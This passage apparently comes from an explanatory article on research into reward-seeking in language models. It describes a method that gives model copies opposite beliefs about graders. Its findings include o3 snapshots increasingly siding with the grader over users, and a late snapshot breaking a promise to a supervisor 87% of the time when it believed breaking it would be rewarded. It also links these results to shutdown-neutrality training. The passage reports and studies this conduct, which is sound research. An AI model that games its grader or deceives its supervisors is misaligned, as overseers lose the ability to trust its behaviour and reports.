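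The researchers therefore gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which, for example, graders reward one style of code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the two styles were swapped. If both copies write code in the style they believe the grader rewards, the model is putting the grader's preferences ahead of the user's. Stating the preferences in a prompt works less well, because models sometimes recognise the test and answer as they think the evaluator wants.

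To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right target, although the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader in three of four evaluations.

They then tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

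One evaluation had the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, when breaking the promise was the way to complete its task. The late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. If it believed the reverse, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For the early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. Before reading any documents, the late snapshot broke the promise about as often as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. Its honesty in the other condition therefore seems to have depended on believing that the grader would reward honesty.

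Other models differ widely. Højmark and colleagues measured how much a belief about the grader shifted a model's choice between two ways of building a list in code. The shift was 33 percentage points for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version trained to cheat on tests. It was 2 points for Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, and 15 points for a version trained to cheat.

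The motive also depends on the setting. A model may think about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation, so Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. Even among coding tasks, the increase during o3's training was clear in some evaluations and uncertain in others. The study doesn't show whether the tendency survives the safety training that o3 received before release. It might, because a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward scores well, which gives training nothing to penalise.

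None of this shows that these models rank every trajectory by expected reward. A model could write code the way its grader prefers and have no preference about how long it runs, or it could prefer a higher score on its current task but not prefer to keep running to get more reward. The measurements also don't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks high scores for some other purpose, such as avoiding modification. Applying the shutdown theorems to either kind of model requires further assumptions about its preferences.

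The results do raise a problem for DReST. Højmark and colleagues warn that training may change what a model believes about its grader without changing what the model wants. If developers applied DReST to a model that already sought reward, it might learn only that graders currently favour varied run lengths. The DReST researchers cite as an advantage that length is easy to observe, but this wouldn't prevent the problem, since a model can seek reward even when its grader is perfectly accurate. This is an inference, as neither group has tested DReST on a reward-seeking model. Reward seeking seems less likely to explain the results for Qwen and Llama, since the prompts never mentioned the penalty for repeating a length.

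Researchers could test for reward-seeking by giving two copies of a DReST-trained model opposite beliefs. One copy would learn that graders reward an even split between trajectory lengths, while users want the highest total score. The other would learn the reverse. If both copies still declined to give anything up to delay shutdown, their neutrality would not depend on what they thought the grader wanted.
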